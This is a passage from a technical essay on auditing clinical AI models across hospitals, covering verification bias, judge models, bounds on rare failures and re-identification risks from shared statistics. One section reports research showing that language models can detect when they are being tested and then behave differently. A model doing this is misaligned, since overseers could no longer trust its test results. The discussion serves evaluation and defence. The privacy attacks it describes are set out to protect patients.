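where *s<sub>g</sub>* is the model's sensitivity in group *g* and *q<sub>g</sub>* is that group's share of the target's cases. If half of the cases at a fourth hospital are severe, the estimate is 70%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. None of the four averages gives this figure, and the random-effects prediction interval could not exclude any value at all.

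This requires each site to send the number of cases and flagged cases in every group, and the target hospital to send the share of its cases in each group. A hospital that has not yet diagnosed its patients may not know those shares, but it can still estimate the overall error rate from the share of all its patients in each group and the sites' errors per group. As in any one-shot design, the sites have to split their counts by group in advance.

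With many characteristics, most groups would be nearly empty, so sites can weight individual patients instead. A patient with characteristics *x* gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{site}}(x)},$$

which is the frequency of such patients in the target population divided by their frequency at the site. Each site then sends the weighted number of errors and the sum of the weights, which the auditor adds up and divides. Working out the weights usually takes another exchange, since a site first needs to know what the target's patients are like.

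Large weights make the estimate less precise. To match a population with equal numbers of severe and mild cases, hospital A would give each severe case a weight of 0.56 and each mild case a weight of 5. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², measures the loss of precision, and for A's 1,000 cases it is only 360. Sites should therefore also send the sum of their squared weights. If the sites have no patients of some kind, such as children, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

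Riley and colleagues report that the Framingham score, another model of cardiovascular risk, predicted 3% more events than occurred among 1.1 million British women. It predicted too many events at ages 40 to 64 and too few at ages 70 to 74, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the overall figure. The score would overestimate risk at a clinic whose patients were mostly in their fifties, and an auditor with results by age could have anticipated this.

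#### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the model is equally accurate for similar patients everywhere. This holds if the hospitals differ only in how common each kind of patient is (covariate shift). It generally fails if the link between patients' characteristics and the outcome also differs.

Suppose the model had instead flagged 810 of the 900 severe cases and 90 of the 100 mild ones at hospital A, and 36 of 60 and 84 of 140 at B. The hospitals' totals are unchanged, but the model now catches 90% of both groups at A and 60% of both at B. Perhaps B's patients arrive earlier in the disease, when laboratory results that would be reassuring at A do not rule it out. Reweighting A's results to B's mix of cases now gives an estimate of 90% for B, 30 points too high. With the first set of counts, the same calculation correctly gives 60%.

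The auditor cannot use the target hospital's characteristics to tell which situation holds, because B has the same 60 severe and 140 mild cases in both. The auditor needs outcomes from the target, or at least evidence that reweighting has worked elsewhere. One check is to leave out each hospital in turn and predict its sensitivity from the others. In the first situation, the combined rates of A and C predict 60% for B. In the second, the prediction from A's rates alone is off by 30 points. Riley and colleagues describe a similar procedure for developing models, in which researchers repeatedly leave out one study and test the model on it.

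Passing this check at three hospitals would not guarantee success at a fourth. A pass is stronger evidence when the hospitals differ in ways that matter, such as their equipment and how early patients arrive, and when the auditor chose the characteristics beforehand. With enough characteristics to choose from, some combination will explain the differences between three hospitals by chance.

An AI lab's figures have the same problem. If a chatbot makes more mistakes on medical questions than on programming questions, a hospital could estimate its own error rate by reweighting the lab's results to match its mix of questions. The estimate would be wrong if the hospital's medical questions were harder than those in the lab's logs.

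### Why SHIR does not settle the choice of average

SHIR, the one-shot regression for sites that differ, can estimate separate coefficients for each hospital. In a regression of the model's misses, it could show that age is related to misses at hospital A but hardly at all at hospital B. These coefficients describe how performance differs, but an auditor who wants one overall figure must still decide how much weight to give each hospital.

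SHIR measures each hospital's departure from a mean that counts all hospitals equally. In the earlier example with the coefficient of age, this mean was 0.3, while weighting hospitals by their number of cases would give 0.43. The equal weights are a convenient way to write the penalty and don't imply that hospitals, rather than patients, should count equally.

Equal coefficients would not imply equal error rates either. If severity raised the chance of detection by the same amount everywhere, SHIR could set every departure to zero, and the model would still miss far more cases at B, where most cases are mild. The hospitals can also have separate intercepts, as the four cohorts did in the study of coronary artery disease, so their overall miss rates can differ even when their patients have the same characteristics.

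An auditor could report that the model caught 84.8% of the cases recorded at the three hospitals, along with each hospital's rate (90%, 60% and 80%) and number of cases. A fourth hospital could use the results by severity as a first estimate, but would need to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

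## When the records misstate what the deployed model does

A fourth hospital that tests the alert model on its own patients must compare the alerts with the diagnoses in its records. Those records can misstate how the model performs in use, which would break the third of the four premises. Some patients never get the test that would reveal their disease, and an alert can change what happens to a patient. If the resulting errors run in the same direction at every hospital, adding hospitals does not reduce them.

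### Patients whom nobody tests

Hospitals find out who has a disease by testing, and the model's alerts prompt some of those tests. Suppose 1,000 patients at a hospital have the disease and the model flags 600 of them. Doctors test every flagged patient but only a tenth of the others, so they diagnose 600 flagged cases and 40 unflagged ones. The sensitivity calculated from the records is 600/640, or 94%. The true sensitivity is 60%. The records overstate it because 360 of the 400 patients the model missed were never diagnosed.

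If the true sensitivity is *s*, and doctors test a share *v*<sub>1</sub> of flagged patients and a share *v*<sub>0</sub> of unflagged ones, the records will show

$$\frac{s\,v_1}{s\,v_1+(1-s)\,v_0}.$$

The number of patients does not appear in this formula. Data from one such hospital give a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96%. Pooling data from 25 such hospitals narrows the interval to 93.4% to 94.1%, which only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

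Statisticians call this verification bias, and machine learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. It can also distort the specificity. Suppose the hospital has 9,000 patients without the disease and the model flags 900 of them, a specificity of 90%. If the hospital leaves untested patients out of the count, only 810 of the 8,100 unflagged healthy patients remain, and the specificity appears to be 47%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes how leaving out unverified patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If the hospital instead records every untested patient as healthy, the specificity comes out at 90%, the sensitivity stays at 94%, and an auditor would see a complete table with nothing unusual in it.

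Published evaluations often have this problem. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, found that only seven of 13 studies checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry. The other six counted only the cancers that screening had detected. *Beyond overall accuracy*, on software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a survey in Lesotho whose prevalence estimates ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts treated people with unverified status.

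#### Correcting for selective testing

If doctors choose at random which unflagged patients to test, the auditor can correct the bias. In the example, they test 850 of the 8,500 unflagged patients and find 40 cases. Applying that rate to all 8,500 gives 400 missed cases and the correct sensitivity of 60%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if doctors had tested everyone. Adding hospitals now reduces this error, and 25 hospitals would bring it to 0.8 points.

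Begg and Greenes proposed this correction for diagnostic tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that such methods performed poorly in simulations with few false negatives. If doctors tested only 1% of unflagged patients, they would expect to find four cases. Finding two would give an estimated sensitivity of 75%, and finding six would give 50%. Hospitals with the same testing policy should therefore add up their counts before anyone applies the correction.

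Doctors rarely test at random, though, because they test the patients who look ill. If their 850 tests had found 200 of the 400 missed cases, the correction would multiply 200 by ten and put the sensitivity at 23%. Without the correction it would be 75%, and the true figure is 60%.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) points out that when the choice of whom to test depends only on recorded characteristics, the result is covariate shift. Sites can then reweight their tested patients as they would for a different population. But doctors also act on things the records may not contain, such as how a patient describes the pain.

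In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass operation. Doctors find out who needs one by catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The data covered 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 in which patients had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

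Among catheterised patients, the models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. The untested patients had no catheterisation result, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. For that outcome, the AUCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance.

The likely reason is that a patient with a normal ECG gets a catheterisation only if something else, such as a blood test, strongly suggests heart disease. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk, and the models learned this pattern. It doesn't hold for patients whom doctors saw no reason to catheterise.

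The change of outcome could explain part of the fall in AUC, but a second experiment avoided that problem. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different heart conditions on a Chinese data set in which every patient had undergone the invasive test, then applied them to the same untested American patients. The model for blocked arteries, which usually show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71, while the model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the 10% of patients with the lowest angina scores, 34% had a major event, compared with 6% among the 10% with the highest scores.

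In the simulations, reweighting by the true probability of being tested fixed the reversal, but reweighting by the ECG alone did not. The true probability depended on information that the model was not given and that an auditor would not normally have.

A more reliable remedy is to test a random sample of unflagged patients, which *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends for tuberculosis screening. One hospital that does this can tell the auditor more than 25 hospitals that follow their usual practice. Auditors can also learn from differences in practice between hospitals. The same model would show a sensitivity of 94% where doctors test a tenth of unflagged patients, 75% where they test half and 60% where they test all of them. Auditors should ask each hospital how many flagged and unflagged patients it tested. If recorded sensitivity is lower at hospitals that test a larger share of unflagged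 patients, selective testing is a likely cause, although the hospitals' patients may also differ.

### Alerts that change the outcome

An alert is supposed to change what doctors do. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, unless they are treated early, and the model flags 80 of them. Early treatment prevents sepsis in 40 of the 80. The records then contain 40 flagged cases and 20 missed ones, a sensitivity of 67% instead of 80%, and the 40 patients who benefited count as false alarms. If treatment had prevented 60 cases, the recorded sensitivity would be 50%.

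The records can also make a harmful model look accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop intensive treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after deployment. According to the paper, a fall in the AUC can be a sign of benefit. Auditors therefore cannot tell from the AUC alone whether a model in use is helping.

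*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. Experts judge what would have happened in the uncertain cases. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose using causal inference to account for treatments that doctors give in response to a prediction. Both approaches require more information than the usual table of alerts and outcomes. The reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI does not require developers to describe how predictions affect treatment, according to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

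#### Predictions made before doctors act

Another problem is that sepsis models use records that include doctors' orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics or a blood culture, which can raise the model's score. The model then appears to predict a diagnosis that the doctor already suspected.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis.

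| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, these signs came before the patient met the criteria. The model also has fewer test results to use early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall in AUC. But an AUC of 0.47 means the model gave doctors no useful warning before they acted.

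The second version did better in a study of 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed each system's data separately and shared only the results. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors showed signs of recognising it.

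The alerts were live during this study, which may have inflated these figures. The definition of sepsis required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version was already issuing alerts, so the earlier rates don't show how often sepsis would be recorded without them. The definition also left out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment, so the study could not count those patients as missed.

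Hospitals can avoid the influence of alerts by running the model silently, with the scores hidden from doctors. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Using Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate order.

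That drop is much larger than in the four-system study, where the equivalent restriction lowered the AUC by no more than about 0.02. Part of it may come from a change in the patients included. A sign of this is that the area under the precision-recall curve, which normally rises when cases are more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. Comparing AUCs from different groups of patients does not isolate the effect of doctors' orders.

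Pooling data from more hospitals with live alerts would not remove these biases, because doctors everywhere respond to alerts. Data from a few hospitals that run the model silently, without showing doctors its alerts, would be more useful. Wong and colleagues could not run the model silently because their sites depended on the alerts for patient care. When a silent run is not possible, an auditor can still ask each site for two sets of counts, one for all predictions made before diagnosis and one for only those made before the first relevant order.

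### One product name, several models

Adding up the three hospitals' counts made sense because they all ran the same alert model with the same threshold. If hospital B had run an older version, the software might have caused the gap between its sensitivity of 60% and A's 90%. The overall figure of 84.8% would then be an average over two models and would change whenever a hospital upgraded.

According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its model, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, with version 1 in the background. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and was lower than version 2's at every site. Comparing versions on the same patients is better than comparing hospitals that have upgraded with those that haven't, because differences between patients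 can't explain the difference in AUC.

Each of the four health systems had tuned version 2 on its own past patients, so the study tested four sets of parameters and cannot show how the untuned model would perform. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At the first site, a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer cases.

Local procedures also affect how many patients a model can help. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the hospital has completed a blood count. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a completed blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% to 54% at the site with the smallest share of exclusions and to 42% at the site with the largest.

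Hospitals must also use the same definition of the disease. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases under one standard definition and 2,366 under another in the same patients, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. If half the hospitals used one definition and half used another, the pooled sensitivity would not measure the model's sensitivity under either.

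A chatbot can vary even more, because two hospitals may license the same language model but give it different standing instructions, connect it to different drug databases and allow it to look up different records. Suppose the model gives a wrong dose in 6% of answers on its own but in only 2% when connected to a hospital's drug database. The lab's figure of 6% would be three times that hospital's actual rate. If the lab replaces the model in July, the year's totals combine results from two models, and nobody can separate them using the totals alone.

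Sites can prevent this by splitting their counts by version, threshold and month, and by describing the instructions and data sources they use. The auditor can then pool sites with matching configurations. Adding a site improves only the estimate for its own group. With 25 sites and five configurations, each estimate would rest on about five sites.

*SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers in its guidance to document modifications they planned in advance. The template's worked example requires a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or outcome prevalence shifts by more than 10%. Such documentation would give auditors the dates at which to split the counts.

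### Grading free text with a judge model

An alert can be checked against the diagnosis once it is known, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer to decide whether it contains an error. Clinicians can read a few hundred answers, while a lab may have millions. Many developers therefore use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's outputs.

Judge models make mistakes, and grading more answers does not correct them. Suppose a judge flags errors in 8% of 5,000 answers. The standard error is only 0.4 percentage points, so the figure looks precise. Clinicians then review another 200 answers drawn at random from the same logs, and the judge grades those too.

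| | Clinicians find an error | Clinicians find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge finds an error | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Judge finds none | 10 | 172 | 182 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The judge and the clinicians agree on 188 of the 200 answers (94%), but the judge misses ten of the 26 errors. When errors are rare, a judge can miss many of them and still have a high agreement rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of judge models in medicine, lists the agreement rate among the measures that studies commonly report. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance and is 0.69 here.

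#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the reviewed answers to correct the judge's average. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\hat Y_i).$$

The first term is the judge's error rate on the *N* unreviewed answers. The second is the average difference between the clinicians' grades *Y* and the judge's grades *Ŷ* on the *n* reviewed answers. In the example, the clinicians found eight more errors than the judge did in 200 answers, a difference of 4 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 8% + 4% = 12%.

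The variance also has two parts:

$$\frac{0.08\times0.92}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.0584}{200}=0.000307.$$

The number 0.0584 is the variance of the differences, which are +1 for ten answers, −1 for two and 0 for the rest. The square root of the total is the standard error, about 1.75 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.6% to 15.4%. The judge's uncorrected rate of 8% is outside this interval.

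The clinicians' grades alone would give an error rate of 13% with a standard error of 2.4 points. Without the judge, clinicians would have to review about 370 answers to match the precision of the combined estimate. Having the judge grade more answers would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 answers the clinicians reviewed. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, the standard error would be 1.71 points.

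Like the debiased lasso, the method corrects a biased estimate, but it does not need a minimum number of reviewed answers to do so. If the reviewed answers are a random sample, the correction is right on average even with 20 answers, although it is then very imprecise.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse than one based on clinicians' grades alone. Song and colleagues show that, when few answers have been reviewed, the basic method helps only if the covariance between the judge's and the clinicians' grades is more than half the variance of the judge's grades. The example meets this condition because the covariance is 0.068 and half the variance of 0.082 is 0.041. Later versions of the method give a weak judge's grades less weight.

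The reviewed answers also need to be representative of the rest. If clinicians mainly review answers that users complained about, the correction will probably be too large. Song and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including using the reviewed data alone, were biased when the chance of review depended on the unknown grade. The lab also needs to avoid tuning the judge on the 200 reviewed answers, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the other 5,000.

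#### Combining several sites

*Federated Prediction-Powered Inference from Decentralized Data* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each site sends its average prediction, its average correction, the variances of both, and the two sample sizes. The central computer adds up the sites' corrected estimates, weighting each by the site's number of records. The sites also train the prediction model jointly, which an audit with a ready-made judge does not require.

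For right-or-wrong grades, each site can send six counts instead. In the example, they are 5,000 answers judged, 400 marked as errors, 200 reviewed, 16 errors found by both the judge and the reviewer, 10 missed by the judge and 2 wrongly marked by the judge. The auditor can calculate all the means and variances from these counts. If 25 sites like this one sent their counts, the standard error of the pooled error rate would fall to 0.35 percentage points.

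The variance formula that Luo and colleagues use works when every site reviews the same share of its records. If one site reviews 200 of its answers and another of the same size reviews only 20, the formula treats them as a single sample of 220. But the second site's correction still gets half the weight, even though it is much less precise. If the differences vary equally at both sites, the reported interval would need to be about 1.7 times as wide. The auditor can avoid this error by calculating the variance of each site's correction separately, multiplying it by the square of the site's weight, and adding the results.

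Luo and colleagues tested the method on public data, including galaxy images and satellite measurements of deforestation, which they divided among simulated sites. They split the records at random in some tests and sorted them first in others so that the sites differed. These tests provide useful evidence about the calculation, but they do not show how a judge model behaves at different hospitals.

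#### Why one site's correction may not fit another

A hospital without clinicians to spare might want to use another site's correction. If the true error rate at a second hospital is 30%, and the judge is as good at spotting errors there as at the first, it would mark 19.3% of the answers as errors. Adding the first site's 4 points gives 23.3%, almost 7 points too low. The judge misses a fixed share of errors, so a hospital with more errors needs a larger correction.

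Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula that handles this case. It uses the judge's sensitivity *q*<sub>1</sub> (here, the share of real errors it marks) and specificity *q*<sub>0</sub> (the share of correct answers it accepts):

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1},$$

where *p̂* is the share of answers the judge marks as errors. In the example *q*<sub>1</sub> is 16/26, or 62%, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 172/174, or 99%. With these values, the formula turns the 19.3% at the second hospital into the correct 30%. At the first hospital it gives 11.3% instead of 12%, with a larger standard error of 2.2 points.

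In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the formula, unlike prediction-powered inference, remained unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the reviewed and unreviewed data. The formula depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both. If the second hospital's chatbot mostly makes dosing errors, and the judge catches only 40% of those, the formula gives an error rate of 19% and the first site's 4-point correction gives 17%, both far below the true 30%.

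Each site should therefore review a random sample of its own answers. The auditor can then compare the judge's sensitivity across sites, although a site with 26 errors can estimate it only to within about 10 percentage points. Sites that use the same judge miss the same kinds of errors, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge is right.

Once people review answers, the judge may even be unnecessary. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a smaller variance than human votes alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, a smaller model was good enough. With better judges, the method will save work on more tasks, but their verdicts will still need to be checked against people's.

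### Severe failures that nobody has seen

For some failures, such as advice to take a fatal dose, even one case in 10,000 may be too many. A site may search thousands of answers and find none. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

$$p\le\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

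If a model produces no failures in 2,000 trials, its failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 1,500 failures per million answers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such limits to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure of the kind it studies, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not an estimate of it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures too rare to appear during development can occur regularly once millions of people use a model.

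Pooling helps a great deal here, because the limit depends on the total number of trials.

| Sites with 2,000 trials each | Total trials | Upper limit if nobody sees a failure | Failures per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 25 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |

If the 25 sites saw one failure in total, the limit would rise to about 95 per million. Each site needs to send only its counts of trials and failures.

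The pooled limit applies to the average failure rate across sites. That average could be 60 failures per million even if one site had 1,500 per million and the other 24 had none. That site's own 2,000 trials cannot rule this out, so pooling does not make it safer for any single hospital to rely on the model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean trials a regulator would need if releasing an unsafe model were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds that the model is unsafe, the regulator would need 915 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. That is about three times as many as the 3/*N* rule gives, partly because the regulator wants stronger evidence than 95% confidence.

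The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they relied on a judge model that detects only 62% of errors, the limit would be 3/(0.62*N*), or about 4.8/*N*. A judge that never detects a certain kind of failure gives no limit for it, however many answers it grades.

#### Trials that are not independent

Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) generates 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. It uses their failure rates to project failures in deployment, and calls its independence assumption a first approximation.

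Suppose a test with this design had found no failures. If the answers were independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%. But if each prompt either always or never triggers the failure, the 100 answers to one prompt count as a single trial. The test then has only 90 trials, and the limit is 3.3%.

Most cases fall between these extremes. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of trials is roughly

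$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of only 0.1 makes 9,000 answers equivalent to about 830 independent trials and raises the limit to 0.36%. If 25 sites ran the same 90 prompts, they would add answers but no new prompts. Logs from 25 hospitals are more varied, but staff at all of them may ask similar questions and never ask the one that triggers a failure. Auditors should ask how many distinct prompts and users the answers came from.

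Another approach is to make rare failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* partly reverses the change that fine-tuning made to a model, samples the failures that appear, and estimates the original failure rate from them. This could save many trials, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities, and the estimate depends on the calculation that links the altered model to the real one.

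#### Models that behave differently under test

The 3/*N* limit applies only to test conditions. If a model recognises the test and fails a tenth as often as it does in ordinary use, the limit for ordinary use is 30/*N*. The auditor doesn't know the actual factor. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model can behave better or worse in a test than in ordinary use. It may behave well because it detects the test, or badly because it infers that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

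There is good evidence that models can tell tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models studied. Some developers look for signs of this awareness in what a model writes, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

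A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how they complied with requests, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. These findings are reassuring for common errors, since a gap of 1 percentage point would matter little to an error rate of 12%. But the same gap is more than 160 times the limit of 0.006% from the 25 pooled sites. Studies that can detect only gaps of that size cannot show that a limit on rare failures holds in ordinary use.

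More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with simulated deployments and production traffic. Traditional tests produced much more awareness of being tested than production did, while the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

Hospitals and labs can avoid the problem by counting failures in logs of ordinary use, where the model was answering real questions. This gives pooled records an advantage over a purpose-built test. But if users report only the failures they notice, a log with no reported failures does not support the 3/*N* limit. Each site would need to have a random sample of its logged answers reviewed, and *N* would be the number reviewed, not the number in the log.

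## What site totals can reveal about patients and institutions

An auditor can learn more about a model when counts are split by version, month, sex and severity, but each count gets smaller, and a small enough count can describe one person. A summary statistic is anonymous only if nobody can work back from it to an individual. Whether someone can do this depends on which other figures are available and what they already know, so a table that is safe alone may be unsafe when combined with another.

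### Small counts and subtraction

Suppose hospital C splits its 1,000 patients by sex, age band and diagnosis, and the table contains a single woman in her twenties, who is a case. Anyone who knows she was a patient there learns her diagnosis. The same can happen with larger counts. If the table has 12 men over 90 and all are cases, it reveals all 12 diagnoses.

Subtracting one published number from another can single out a patient even when both numbers are large. Hospital B reports that the model missed 80 of its 200 cases. If a later table leaves out the patients from one village and gives 79 of 199, the village has one patient with the disease, and the model missed that patient. Blanking out a small cell also fails if the hospital publishes the total, because anyone can subtract the other cells from it.

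Totals that a hospital updates daily also have this problem, because someone can subtract yesterday's figures from today's. Avraam and colleagues recommend running DataSHIELD on a fixed snapshot of the data instead of a live database, which prevents such comparisons.

### Reading diagnoses from a ROC curve

An exact ROC curve contains the patients' diagnoses in order of score. As the threshold falls past each patient's score, the curve moves up if the patient is a case and to the right if not. If five patients have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the curve goes up, right, up, right, right, then the patients with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are the cases. Someone who can match scores to people, perhaps by running the model on details they already know about them, can learn their diagnoses.

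In a group this small, the AUC alone can reveal the diagnoses. The cases score higher than the non-cases in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. If an attacker knows that there are two cases, only one arrangement of the diagnoses gives that value. In larger groups many arrangements give the same AUC, but an attacker who knows every diagnosis except one can often use the AUC to work out the last.

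*DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two published attacks that use ROC curves. Matthews and Harel reproduced the data behind a ROC curve from the curve and some of the true records. Stoddard and colleagues showed that an attacker can guess the labels, draw the resulting curve and compare it with the published one.

Score histograms hide the order of patients within each bin, which makes these attacks harder. But a good model's top bin may contain only cases. In the advertising data that Sun and colleagues used, 79 of the 100 highest-scoring records were positive, compared with 26% of all records.

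### Finding out who was in the data

Averages over many people can reveal whether a particular person was among them when an attacker can easily get some individual-level information about that person (*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2020).

Suppose hospital C publishes the share of its 50 cases that have each of 500 characteristics. An attacker knows which of them a neighbour has (*x<sub>k</sub>* is 1 or 0) and how common each one is among people with the disease elsewhere (*p<sub>k</sub>*). With *m<sub>k</sub>* for the hospital's published share, the attacker calculates

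$$T=\sum_{k}(x_k-p_k)(m_k-p_k).$$

*T* is zero on average if the neighbour is not one of the 50 cases, but tends to be positive if she is, because her record has pulled each published share slightly towards her own values. For *d* independent characteristics and *n* people, the shift is about √(*d*/*n*) standard deviations, or 3.2 for hospital C. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders would recognise about 94% of C's cases, but only 17% of the 1,000 at hospital A. Hospital variables are correlated, so the real figures would be lower. Still, a rule against publishing small counts would not block most of the shares, because each is an average over 50 people.

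### What a Hessian contains

SHIR, the one-shot regression for sites that differ, requires each site to send a Hessian. In linear regression, this is *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* divided by the number of patients. The site also sends that number, so the recipient can calculate *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X*. If a variable is coded 1 for patients who have a trait and 0 for the others, its diagonal entry in *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* is the number of patients with the trait. The entry for two such variables is the number of patients with both traits.

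If only one patient has a rare disease, the disease's diagonal entry is 1 and the rest of its row is that patient's complete record, including every other diagnosis and, if age is one of the variables, the patient's exact age.

Hanada and colleagues show that a very small site can reveal all its records in this way. Their example has three patients and three variables: a positive COVID-19 test, male sex and drive-through testing. The diagonal entries are 1, 1 and 0, and all the others are 0. So one patient tested positive, one was male, nobody used the drive-through, and the patient who tested positive was not the male patient. Only one set of three records fits these entries, ignoring the order of the patients.

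Logistic regression gives each patient a weight between 0 and 0.25, so the diagonal of the Hessian no longer contains plain counts. A row for a trait that only one patient has still contains that patient's record, multiplied by a single weight. If the model has an intercept, the intercept's entry in that row is the weight, and dividing the row by it recovers the record. Sites can reduce the risk by dropping rare variables before they calculate the Hessian, and an auditor who only wants error rates doesn't need the Hessian at all.

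### DataSHIELD's filters and what they miss

By default, a DataSHIELD site will not return a table if any cell counts only one or two people, or create a subset with fewer than three rows. It also withholds residuals and individual predictions. Analysts can see these limits, but only the site can change them. DataSHIELD's *Disclosure control* guidance notes that a minimum of five is the most common rule elsewhere and that many census providers are moving to ten. Sites that study rare diseases may need to lower the minimum to one, which removes the protection.

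The minimum applies only to cells that are not empty, so a table with 12 cases and no non-cases among men over 90 would pass. The rule for subsets checks how many patients remain, not how many were removed, so an analyst could take one patient out of 200 and subtract the new results from the old ones. DataSHIELD has a stricter setting that blocks the functions used for this, but the default described in March 2025 leaves them available. Hospitals that have agreed on a fixed set of tables with an auditor could prepare the groups themselves and use the stricter setting.

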